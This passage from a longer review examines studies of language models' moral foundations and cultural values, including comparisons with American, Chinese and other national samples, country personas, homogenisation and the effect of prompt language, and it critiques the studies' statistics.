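Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Kirgis used 116 vignettes instead of the questionnaire. Each describes an act, which respondents rate from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In a fairness vignette, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A sample of Americans had already rated the same acts.

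On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The models and the Americans still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order.

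Kirgis also tested whether the severity of models' judgments correlates across the foundations as the theory predicts. In the models tested, severity scores for loyalty, authority and purity rose and fell together, as predicted. The theory also groups care with fairness, but scores for these two did not reliably rise and fall together. Care scores instead rose and fell with those for authority and purity, perhaps because every company tries to prevent harmful output of all kinds.

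A principal component analysis then showed where the models differed most. The largest component mainly reflected how severely they rated disloyalty, and the next contrasted purity with fairness and liberty. This method finds the directions of greatest variation in any data, whether or not the theory behind the questions is right, although Kirgis describes the analysis in summary as a validation of the theory. The correlations between foundations test the theory more directly, and they support it only in part. They also depend on 21 models from six companies, and models from the same company tended to cluster together, so the sample contains far fewer than 21 independent cases.

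In the same analysis, the larger and more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the American average than their predecessors, having moved towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), tested GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-V3 on 90 of the vignettes. All six judged violations of care and fairness more severely than violations of loyalty, authority and purity. The average difference ranged from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude 3. This agrees with Kirgis's result but adds less support than it seems to, because the study had no human sample and people may show a similar difference on the same vignettes.

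### Why the profiles conflict

The split between conservative and liberal results most closely matches the models' age. The conservative results come from GPT-3, PaLM and models related to BERT, and the liberal results come from chatbots released later. Kirgis found that individual companies' models changed in the same direction. But age is only a proxy for whatever developers did differently, and the studies also used different questions and human comparison groups.

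The later stages of training may affect whose answers a model's default answers resemble. Abdulhai and colleagues believed that OpenAI had used human feedback to train DaVinci3, and suggested that this had corrected a slightly conservative bias. Their figures only partly support that suggestion. DaVinci3 was further than DaVinci2 from the anonymous conservatives (a total gap of 2.77, against 1.23), but both models were 4.03 from the anonymous liberals. DaVinci3 was closer than DaVinci2 to American liberals (3.87, against 4.83), but it was still closer to American moderates and conservatives than to them.

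More recent comparisons of models before and after the later stages of training don't show a single direction of change either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven before-and-after pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It reports that the pretrained models already represented all five moral foundations separately, and that later training changed these representations differently across families. The paper measured how models represent moral language, so its results don't show which foundation a model would rate highest.

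*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how models balance a culture's norms against an individual's preferences. Training after the first stage moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards individual preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. Such training can therefore change the values in a model's answers, but the direction depends on what the developer rewards.

The choice of questionnaire matters too. The original questionnaire asks about abstract principles, while the vignettes ask about particular acts. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave both to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). Oliver and colleagues summarise the result as a lack of correlation between the two sets of scores. A model could therefore look conservative on the questionnaire and liberal on the vignettes. Using vignettes can't explain the whole liberal profile,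 though, because the chatbots' high universalism scores came from Schwartz's questionnaire. A useful test would be to give current models the original questionnaire and compare their answers with those of the human groups that Abdulhai and colleagues used.

The result also depends on which human group the model is compared with, because even a "moderate" profile differs from place to place. In the Norwegian sample in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, people scored 5 to 7 points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness, or roughly one point per item on a six-point scale. A model with a gap of half a point per item would look traditional compared with these Norwegians but might look liberal compared with a population that rates all five foundations about equally.

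A model's answers can also be both conservative and Western. American conservatives belong to a WEIRD population, so a model could resemble them and still be far from most people in Egypt or Pakistan. Pellert et al. and Kirgis compared models only with Americans, so their results show where the models fall within American politics, not among the world's cultures.

Uniform answers, like those of the invented Model B, could also explain part of the conservative result. American liberals tend to rate care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives rate all five more evenly. Suppose liberals average 4 on care and fairness and 2 on the rest, and conservatives average 3 on all five. A model that answers 3 to every item would match the conservative averages exactly and differ from the liberal averages by a total of 5 points.

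Abdulhai and colleagues attribute DaVinci2's resemblance to conservatives to the fairly even weight it gave the five moral foundations, although its answers weren't that uniform, since it rated care and fairness highest and authority lowest. When they told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, it rated fairness lower, and its answers resembled those of real conservatives less than they had with no instruction. Its default resemblance to conservatives may therefore have had little to do with conservative beliefs.

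For recent chatbots, the liberal profile is better supported than the conservative one. It appears in models from several companies and in results from both the vignettes and Schwartz's questionnaire. Some early models may really have had a conservative profile, but much of it could have come from uniform answers and the choice of human comparison group.

### Models built in China and Europe

If developers' cultures shaped their models, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. Besides the survey questions, they gave each model the MFQ-2 in both English and Chinese and compared its answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. They standardised each respondent's ratings so that a habit of choosing high numbers would not affect the result, then measured how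 closely each model's pattern of answers across the 36 items matched the participants' patterns.

All 20 models gave answers closer to the Americans'. On the MFQ-2, the researchers found no sign that Chinese models leaned less towards American answers than American models did. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but this difference was a tenth the size of the overall gap between the two countries.

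Care was the main reason for the gap on the MFQ-2. The models and the Americans rated care above every other foundation, while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Removing the care items reduced the gap by about a third. Removing the loyalty or authority items made it slightly larger, so the models' resemblance to Americans did not come from low ratings for loyalty or authority. In Kirgis's vignettes, by contrast, loyalty separated the models most clearly from people.

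One of the study's checks suggests that the raw gap is somewhat too large. The Chinese participants' average ratings matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese participants. The Chinese participants probably agreed less with one another, which would make them harder for any single set of answers to match. But the gap was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so this can't explain the models' whole gap.

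Chinese regulations require models to reflect socialist values, which makes the result more surprising. Haslett and colleagues offer several explanations but can't test them because the companies don't publish their training data. About half the text on the web is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Developers in both countries also train models to avoid harm, which is close to what the care items measure.

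In other comparisons, Chinese developers appear to have a larger influence on their models' answers. Xuelin Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. Their only human sample was 30 Chinese university students. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions from their responses to debate statements and concluded that the Chinese models together reflect Chinese values. That conclusion depends heavily on Qwen, which matched China on every dimension. DeepSeek, however, scored low on power distance, close to the American models. The study also used Chinese for the Chinese models and English for the American ones, so language could explain some of the difference.

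Which company built a model may matter more than which country it comes from. On Kirgis's vignettes, models from DeepSeek, Meta and xAI gave answers closer to the average American's than the most recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. Oliver and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 was the strictest of their six models, with an average rating of 2.69, compared with 2.10 to 2.29 for the others. It was also stricter about purity than Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.92 compared with 2.36), but it put care and fairness first, as the American models did.

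The newest models in any of these comparisons come from a study of translation. In *Faithful or evasive?*, Zhu and Yin (2026) asked four Chinese and four American models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, to rank five English versions of Chinese political terms such as "a community with a shared future for mankind". All eight preferred the most faithful translations, and models with similar rankings did not group by country. However, the study measured preferences about translation rather than moral values, and with four models from each country it could have detected only a large difference.

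Evidence about European models comes almost entirely from Mistral, a French company. In Oliver and colleagues' study, its model judged care and fairness violations 0.60 points more severely than other violations, a gap smaller than GPT-4's but larger than Grok 3's. Overall, it judged violations about as severely as Claude, GPT-4 and Grok 3 did. Since the study included no French participants, it can't show whether a model built in France answers more like French people than an American model does.

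## Answers given on behalf of a named country

Naming a country in a prompt usually changes a model's answers, but the new answers may be no closer to those of the people who live there. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking models to estimate how people in a country would answer, or to answer as someone from that country (a persona). Most of the studies found that models matched people's answers more closely for Western countries. The exception is a persona study that reports the same advantage in its text, although its tables don't show it.

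### Estimates for 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, Zewail and colleagues compared models' estimates for 48 countries with the MFQ-2 ratings of 90,802 people. The preprint has the same title but a slightly larger human sample of 93,198.

Dolan reports that OpenAI's models gave 103,680 responses. Ten repetitions of 36 statements for 48 countries come to 17,280 responses per model, so the total implies six versions of GPT. These versions included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all released by May 2024. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

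The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia endorse moral concerns overall, and underestimated this for non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. For individual moral foundations, estimates of care and authority tended to be too high for Western countries, while estimates of equality and purity were too low for most countries, particularly in less Westernised regions.

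The Euclidean distance between estimates and human scores was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. A map from the paper, reproduced in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), shows that GPT-4o estimated overall moral concern more accurately for Western nations. So the models' estimates were too high for Western countries, but their errors were smaller than for other countries.

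One possible explanation was that the researchers had asked about Moroccans or Indonesians in English. They therefore collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using questionnaires in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The language of the prompt is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the models may have learned about these countries mostly from English text.

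To check whether the errors came from something peculiar to the MFQ-2, the researchers repeated the comparison with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that treats morality as seven strategies for cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. The human data came from 63 countries and 29 languages. The estimates for non-Western populations were again far from people's answers, so the result doesn't depend on one theory's list of moral concerns.

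The researchers also looked for features of countries that might explain the errors. Co-author Mohammad Atari told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately where the press is freer, as in the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could give models more candid writing about a society to learn from. But the Netherlands and Sweden are also rich, highly educated and culturally close to the countries that supply much of the training text.

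The human scores also have a weakness, because online surveys tend to reach educated people. If these people hold more Western values than the rest of the population, the models' errors about the whole population could be larger than the study found.

### Stereotyping and homogenisation

Zewail and colleagues call these errors moral stereotyping. People who know little about a group tend to rely on generalisations, and they often overestimate the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimate those of others. The researchers suspected that language models would show a similar pattern because much of their training text comes from Western societies.

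The direction of the errors fits that account, but it also fits homogenisation, in which a model gives overly similar answers for different countries. In the invented example below, both sets of estimates are too high for the Western country and too low for the other.

| | Western country | Non-Western country |
|---|---|---|
| People's average rating | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Uniform estimates | 3.6 | 3.6 |
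| Reversed estimates | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The uniform estimates are the same for both countries, so they do not favour the West. The reversed estimates favour it because they are higher for the Western country, where moral concern is actually lower. Both would support the statement by Aliah Zewail, the lead author, that models portray less-WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

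Human averages probably do differ in the direction of this example, at least on some foundations. When Atari and colleagues developed the MFQ-2, they found that people in less-WEIRD populations endorsed loyalty and purity more strongly. A model that hardly distinguished between countries would therefore make errors much like the ones in the study. Checking the order and spread of the estimates for the 48 countries would help separate the two explanations. Estimates in roughly the right order but too close together would indicate homogenisation, while estimates in the wrong order would be evidence of a favourable stereotype of the West.

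Neither explanation covers all the errors. The models underestimate purity and equality for most countries, and the preprint reports that they overestimate care. These errors go in the same direction for many different countries. Recent chatbots also tend to rate care high and purity low in their default answers, so a model's own defaults may influence its estimates of other people's values. That would explain the errors for care and purity better than the one for equality.

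### Personas from 19 countries

In July 2025, Münker gave the MFQ-2 to six models with personas from 19 countries. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times per country, giving 205,200 ratings if every answer was usable. The human scores came from the 19 populations in which Atari and colleagues had tested the questionnaire.

The six models, all from 2023 or 2024, were a smaller and a larger one each from Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and Alibaba's Qwen in China. The smaller ones have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones have 70 to 123 billion. Münker chose models that anyone can download, so that other researchers could repeat the work, and left out those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

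Münker's three main conclusions are that the models homogenise moral differences between countries, that they represent Western countries better than non-Western ones, and that larger models are not consistently better. Readers can check these conclusions against the paper's own tables. The table below shows the average gaps between each model and people in the five European and five African countries, in Japan, and in all 19 countries. The last column counts the questionnaire items on which a model's answers differed significantly between personas, out of those Münker could test.

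| Model | Europe | Africa | Japan | All countries | Items that differed by persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.65 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 1.64 | 21 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.98 | 1.39 | 4.34 | 2.01 | 21 of 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.57 | 4.02 | 1.71 | 3.49 | 2 of 35 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2.82 | 1.04 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.92 | 0.82 | 34 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 3.19 | 1.14 | 33 of 36 |

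The figures don't support a Western advantage. Across the six models, the average gap between the personas and real people is 1.57 for the European countries and 1.42 for the African ones, so the African personas were slightly closer. Four of the six models did better on Africa. Mistral 7B's gaps are so large that they could distort the average, but without it the difference between the regions is larger, with average gaps of 1.17 for Europe and 0.90 for Africa.

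Europe is an imperfect proxy for the West because the five European countries include Russia. Counting Belgium, France, Ireland, Switzerland and New Zealand as Western gives an average gap of 1.60 for Western countries and 1.72 for the other 14. Most of that small difference comes from Japan, which has the largest average gap of any country, at 2.97. Without Japan, the non-Western average falls to 1.63.

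Mistral 7B's results suggest a possible cause of the gaps. Its answers were closest to those of people in Japan and New Zealand, where the other five models did relatively badly, and furthest from those of people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where all the others except Qwen2.5 7B did better than their own averages. This pattern would appear if Mistral 7B gave low ratings for every country, most of the other models gave high ones, and people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia rated most statements higher than people in Japan and New Zealand did. A model's gap would then depend largely on whether its ratings were generally about as high as the country's, and would reveal little about whether it had captured the country's moral priorities.

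The sizes of the gaps are also suspect. Seven of the 114 figures exceed 4, the largest mean absolute difference possible on the MFQ-2. Six of these are for Mistral 7B, and the other is Llama 3.3 70B's 4.34 for Japan. Figures above 4 would be possible if the gaps were Euclidean distances across the six foundations. The comparisons between countries would then still be meaningful, but a gap of 1.57 would be much less serious than it looks. If the cause was a mistake in handling unusable answers, the comparisons might be wrong as well.

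The tables support the conclusion about size, but they cover only three pairs of models. The larger Mistral model was much closer to people than the smaller one, but the larger Llama and Qwen models were further away than their smaller counterparts. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

### Why a significant difference can still be inaccurate

Münker bases the claim of homogenisation partly on an analysis of variance. For each item, this test compares the variation between country personas with the variation between repeated runs of the same persona. A significant result means that the personas' answers differ more than random variation between runs would easily explain.

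In the paper's table, most results were significant for every model except Mistral 7B. The other five gave significantly different answers for different countries on 141 of the 167 items that Münker could test, or 84%. This contradicts the text, which says that most results were not significant and concludes that the answers for different countries were often statistically indistinguishable. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which the text describes as failing to differentiate in most cases, did so on 21 of 36 items. The five models distinguished between countries most consistently on authority, where 29 of 30 results were significant.

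Mistral 7B does fit the description. Two of its 35 tests were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B's average answers varied more between countries than Llama 3.1 8B's did, but much of that variation could have been noise.

A significant difference shows that the country's name affected the answers, but not whether it affected them correctly. Suppose people in one country give chastity an average rating of 2, and people in another give it 4. A model that answers about 3.0 for the first country and 3.2 for the second would produce a significant difference over 50 runs if its answers hardly varied within each country, but it would capture only a tenth of the real difference. A model that answered 4 for the first and 2 for the second would also produce a significant difference, but in the wrong direction.

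The models could therefore have homogenised the countries and still produced all those significant results. Comparing the spread of a model's country averages with the spread of the human averages would show whether they did. Münker plots these averages for two of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B's averages are closer together than the human ones, especially on authority and loyalty, which is better evidence of homogenisation than the significance tests are. Its answers still differed significantly between countries on all six authority items, so the differences were reliable but smaller than those between people.

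### Estimates of which acts people consider justifiable

Other studies use questions about particular acts. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they found 19 acts, including divorce and taking bribes. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked people in about 40 countries whether eight behaviours, such as drinking alcohol, were morally acceptable.

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether models trained mainly on English text had learned how these judgments vary. For each country and act, they gave the model two sentences, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". The score was the difference between the logarithms of the two endings' probabilities:

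Score = log p("always justifiable") − log p("never justifiable")

A positive score means that the model assigned a higher probability to the approving sentence. The researchers averaged the scores over five pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong", and correlated the results with the survey averages. For GPT-3, the correlation was 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with Pew. With multiple-choice questions, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66. For GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, the correlation with the World Values Survey was only 0.21.

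When the prompt named no country, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with a separate set of moral ratings from English speakers. Those ratings covered less contentious matters, such as whether one should kill people, so the correlation doesn't prove that GPT-3 matched English speakers' moral views twice as well as those of named countries. Comparing countries on the same acts gives better evidence, and there the match was closer for rich Western countries than for others.

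The errors often made countries look more alike than they were. GPT-3 underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries found homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. It overestimated how acceptable people in other countries found abortion, euthanasia, casual sex, political violence and wife-beating. The errors on political violence and wife-beating are harder to attribute to this pattern, because countries differ little on wife-beating. Ramezani and Xu warned that such errors could lead a model to produce stereotypes about these societies.

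The researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the Pew results. It could reproduce sentences from the survey's website, but neither the scores it suggested for countries nor their order matched the real data.

### Two studies of more models

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to about 20 models. On the World Values Survey, correlations were 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B. Several open models did much worse, including Llama 3.3 70B at 0.04 and Llama 2 70B at −0.33. The paper concludes that larger models and those trained to follow instructions often reflect people's moral attitudes better.

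The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers calculated the open models' scores from the probabilities of sentences, but asked the GPT models to write a rating from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. The GPT models may have done better because the same information is easier to express in a written rating than in sentence probabilities.

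A later paper from the same university, *EvalMORAAL*, shows how much the method matters. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) scored 20 models in both ways. To get a written rating, they told the model to recall a country's norms about an act, reason about whether people there would accept it, and then give a number. They averaged five such answers. The table compares the two papers' correlations with the World Values Survey.

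| Model | Earlier paper | *EvalMORAAL*, sentence probabilities | *EvalMORAAL*, written ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 (written rating) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 (written rating) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 (written rating) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 (sentence probabilities) | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In *EvalMORAAL*, written ratings gave higher correlations than probabilities for every model, and the brief reasoning may explain why GPT-4o did so much better than in the earlier paper. The change for Llama 3.3 70B is harder to explain, because both papers scored it from the probabilities of nearly the same sentences, yet the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.66. *EvalMORAAL* also reports probability scores for GPT-4o, although the earlier paper says that OpenAI's interface didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Until these discrepancies are explained, a single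 correlation from either paper is weak evidence about a particular model.

Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation in *EvalMORAAL*, at 0.90, which seems to suggest that it knew the moral attitudes of 55 countries very well. But the correlation covers every combination of country and act, so it mixes two kinds of knowledge: that people generally condemn stealing more than divorce, and that some countries accept divorce more than others. A model can do well with the first kind alone. Suppose there are only two countries and two acts, with scores from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable):

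| | Country 1, divorce | Country 1, stealing | Country 2, divorce | Country 2, stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Model | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

This model gives the same answers for both countries, yet its answers still have a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers. A fairer test of cultural knowledge would correlate the model's scores with people's scores across countries, separately for each act.

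*EvalMORAAL* also found a regional gap, with an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Matches were poorest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, much as in the study of 48 countries. The use of correlation could explain part of the gap. If people in a country condemn divorce and homosexuality nearly as strongly as theft, their scores for different acts will be close together, and errors of the same size will lower the correlation more. Comparing the average size of the errors by region would avoid this.

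The treatment of missing answers could also affect the regional comparison. In the earlier paper, the researchers replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging ratings that run from 1 to 10, so someone who declined to answer counted as condemning the act even more strongly than someone who answered "never justifiable". *EvalMORAAL* instead treated missing answers as neutral, assigning them a 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A country where many people won't answer questions about homosexuality would look stricter under the first rule and more moderate under the second.

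### Measuring homogenisation directly

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared how much scores for each act varied between countries in surveys and in the models' answers, which Münker's tests did not do. On the World Values Survey acts, the average variance was 0.075 in the survey scores and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' scores. The difference was greatest for sex before marriage, the most divisive act, where the variance was 0.219 in the survey scores and 0.001 in those from BLOOM, a multilingual model.

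These figures have two serious limits as evidence of homogenisation. The models were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than a billion parameters each, far smaller than the chatbots people use. Their scores also came from differences in log-probability, which have no natural equivalent on the survey's scale, so a variance of 0.01 in those scores isn't necessarily smaller than a variance of 0.07 in people's ratings.

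No model showed a statistically significant tendency to vary its answers most on the acts on which countries disagree most, a comparison that doesn't depend on the units. When the researchers asked the models directly whether two countries' judgments of an act were similar, accuracy was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The paper interprets the models' answers as fairly liberal because they rated most acts as more acceptable than people did, but that seems too generous. The average score across all 19 acts, which include theft, bribery and wife-beating, was above zero for every model, while the human average was −0.58. Such high averages are better evidence that these small models couldn't do the task than that they held Western values. The study therefore provides evidence of homogenisation in small, old models but doesn't show whether it occurs in newer ones.

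### Models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Surveying thousands of people in dozens of countries is slow and expensive, so some social scientists have proposed asking language models instead. Argyle and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, which Münker cites, that models given suitable descriptions of people could reproduce how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. If this worked across countries, a researcher could run an international survey in an afternoon.

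Zewail draws the opposite conclusion from the 48-country study: "social scientists should not replace human participants with LLMs". The errors the study found are especially harmful to comparisons between countries, because errors in opposite directions add up. Suppose people average 3.4 on a foundation in the United States and 4.0 in Morocco. If a model overestimates the American score by 0.3 and underestimates the Moroccan one by 0.3, it will put both at 3.7. Each error might seem tolerable, but together they erase the difference the researcher wanted to study.

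Models used as stand-ins for survey respondents would also be least reliable where they could save the most work, since they did worst on the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. A researcher can't tell how wrong the models are about a country without surveying people there, and once that survey exists, the simulated one adds little.

Other objections apply even within one country. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models are not a substitute for human participants, and found that small changes in wording made the models' ratings match people's less well. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave the moral foundations questionnaire to open models with political personas. The answers varied widely between repetitions and correlated only weakly with those of real people. The conservative personas' answers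 were particularly unlike those of real conservatives.

Better prompts may reduce some of these errors. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought models' answers closer to people's with simple changes to the questions, including on beliefs about family and gender roles in 32 countries. The method is worth testing further, and models may already be useful for trying out a questionnaire before people answer it. But these results don't yet justify using simulated answers to report what people in an unsurveyed country believe.

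### Findings that recur across designs

The Western advantage is the most consistent finding. It appears in both moral foundations scores and judgments of particular acts, and in models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found it with a different method, putting moral questions to a model in several languages and comparing the answers with national surveys. Some of the studies don't measure accuracy well, but their weaknesses differ, so a shared flaw is unlikely to explain all the results.

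Münker's tables are the main evidence against it. That study asked models to answer as personas, while most of the others asked what people in a country believe, and a model may be worse at answering as a Belgian than at describing what Belgians believe. The study also had no American, Canadian or Australian sample, so it couldn't show an advantage for the countries that probably supply the most English text. Its table also contains impossible figures, so the study gives little reason to doubt the others.

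The evidence for homogenisation is less direct. The errors of GPT-3 and of the newer models in the 48-country study would both tend to shrink real differences between countries, but direct measurements of how much models' answers vary between countries come mainly from small models. There is less support for moral stereotyping in the stronger sense, where models treat Western societies as more moral, because homogenisation could produce many of the same errors.

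In *EvalMORAAL*, larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. The three Claude 3 models scored 0.69, 0.73 and 0.90 on the World Values Survey, and Mistral Large scored 0.81 against 0.77 for Mistral 7B. But differences between developers could outweigh size. The small model Phi-3 scored 0.83, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 0.75. In Münker's two reversals, the larger Llama and Qwen models did worse, but they were answering as personas. Making a model larger may therefore improve its information about countries more reliably than its ability to answer as someone who lives there.

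## What changes when the question is asked in another language

People who use a chatbot in Arabic or Japanese rarely say which country they live in, so the language of the question may be the only sign of their culture in the prompt. A model's answers in Arabic might reflect the values of Arabic speakers, who wrote much of the Arabic text in its training data. Alternatively, its answers might reflect the same values in every language, learned mostly from English text. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, add a third possibility, that the answers change with the language but come no closer to those of its speakers.

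*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the first hypothesis. When the World Values Survey asked people to choose between freedom and security, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. The researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to answer as people from Jordan. When prompted in English, the model gave freedom a probability of 100%. When prompted in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79%. Both prompts named Jordan, so the change must have come from the language or the translated wording.

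Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found a similar change in styles of thinking. GPT's answers emphasized relationships and context more in Chinese, and independence and analysis more in English. In a critical reply, Sun and Wang (2025) called such tendencies fragile.

### Early multilingual models

Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues tested an older kind of model in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023). They compared XLM-R, which represents text in many languages as numbers, with separate models for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. They used the models' representations to calculate how good or bad each model rated an action. XLM-R's ratings of verbs such as "steal" and "thank" correlated well with people's in all five languages, at 0.74 to 0.86.

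The models did worse on the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Their scores differed between languages, but not in the way people's scores differ between countries. Some errors came from misunderstanding the language. XLM-R rated the German phrase "Pures Gift" as good, although it means "pure poison", probably because "Gift" looks like the English word "gift". A researcher who saw only the score might have mistaken this error for a difference in German morals.

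### The MFQ-2 in eight languages

In a December 2024 paper, Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each model completed it 100 times per language, using official translations of the statements. The prompts did not name a country.

The language often made a large difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.40 on loyalty in Russian but 2.46 in Spanish, a gap of almost two points on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini was steadier, with loyalty scores between 3.21 and 3.92. Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English moral norms on all of them. The results rule out identical answers in every language, but adaptation also requires the scores to move towards those of the people who speak each language.

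Purity scores in Arabic are a useful test because people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco endorse purity especially strongly. The table gives each model's purity scores in English and Arabic, and purity's rank among its six foundation scores in each language.

| Model | English score | Arabic score | English rank | Arabic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.18 | 2.83 | 5th | 2nd |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.35 | 3.75 | 5th | 2nd |
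| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.67 | 2.85 | Joint 5th | 3rd |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.61 | 1.82 | 6th | 5th |

Purity scores were higher in Arabic for two models and lower for the other two, so they are inconclusive. The ranks fit the first hypothesis better, since purity ranked higher in Arabic for all four models.

Response style could explain why the scores and ranks give different results. Some people use the top of a rating scale more freely than others, whatever the question, and this habit varies between populations. A model's ratings could also vary between languages if, for example, the translated label for a 4 sounds stronger in one language than in another. On every foundation, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores were the highest of the eight languages in Russian, with a tie on care, and the lowest or second lowest in Spanish. This pattern looks more like a difference in how the model used the scale than in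 its moral priorities.

Comparing ranks removes the effect of a general tendency to give high or low ratings, but it can exaggerate small differences. GPT-4o-mini's six Arabic scores all fell between 3.46 and 3.92, so purity could rank second without scoring much higher than those ranked below it. The Arabic results therefore only suggest that the models' priorities moved towards those of Arabic speakers.

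Aksoy also compared English, French, Russian and Spanish, which the study classes as WEIRD, with the other four languages. All four models scored higher on loyalty in the WEIRD languages, although people in less-WEIRD populations tend to endorse loyalty more strongly. The result depends partly on the doubtful choice to class Russian as WEIRD. Moving it to the other group would cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty gap from 0.57 to about 0.13. Aksoy reports that purity was also higher in the WEIRD languages for every model, but seems to have swapped GPT-4o-mini's two averages. Averaging that model's scores for individual languages gives 3.21 for the WEIRD group and 3.47 for the others.

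To compare the models with people, Aksoy drew 100 respondents for each of six languages, leaving out Chinese and Farsi for lack of data. With the languages combined, GPT-4o-mini didn't differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority, nor did GPT-3.5-Turbo on loyalty or proportionality. Llama 3.1 matched people only on care, and Mistral NeMo differed from them on all six foundations. However, combining languages can hide errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average loyalty score was close to people's even though its scores for individual languages were nearly two points apart. When each language was compared separately, the models were closest to people in English and often further away in Arabic and Japanese.

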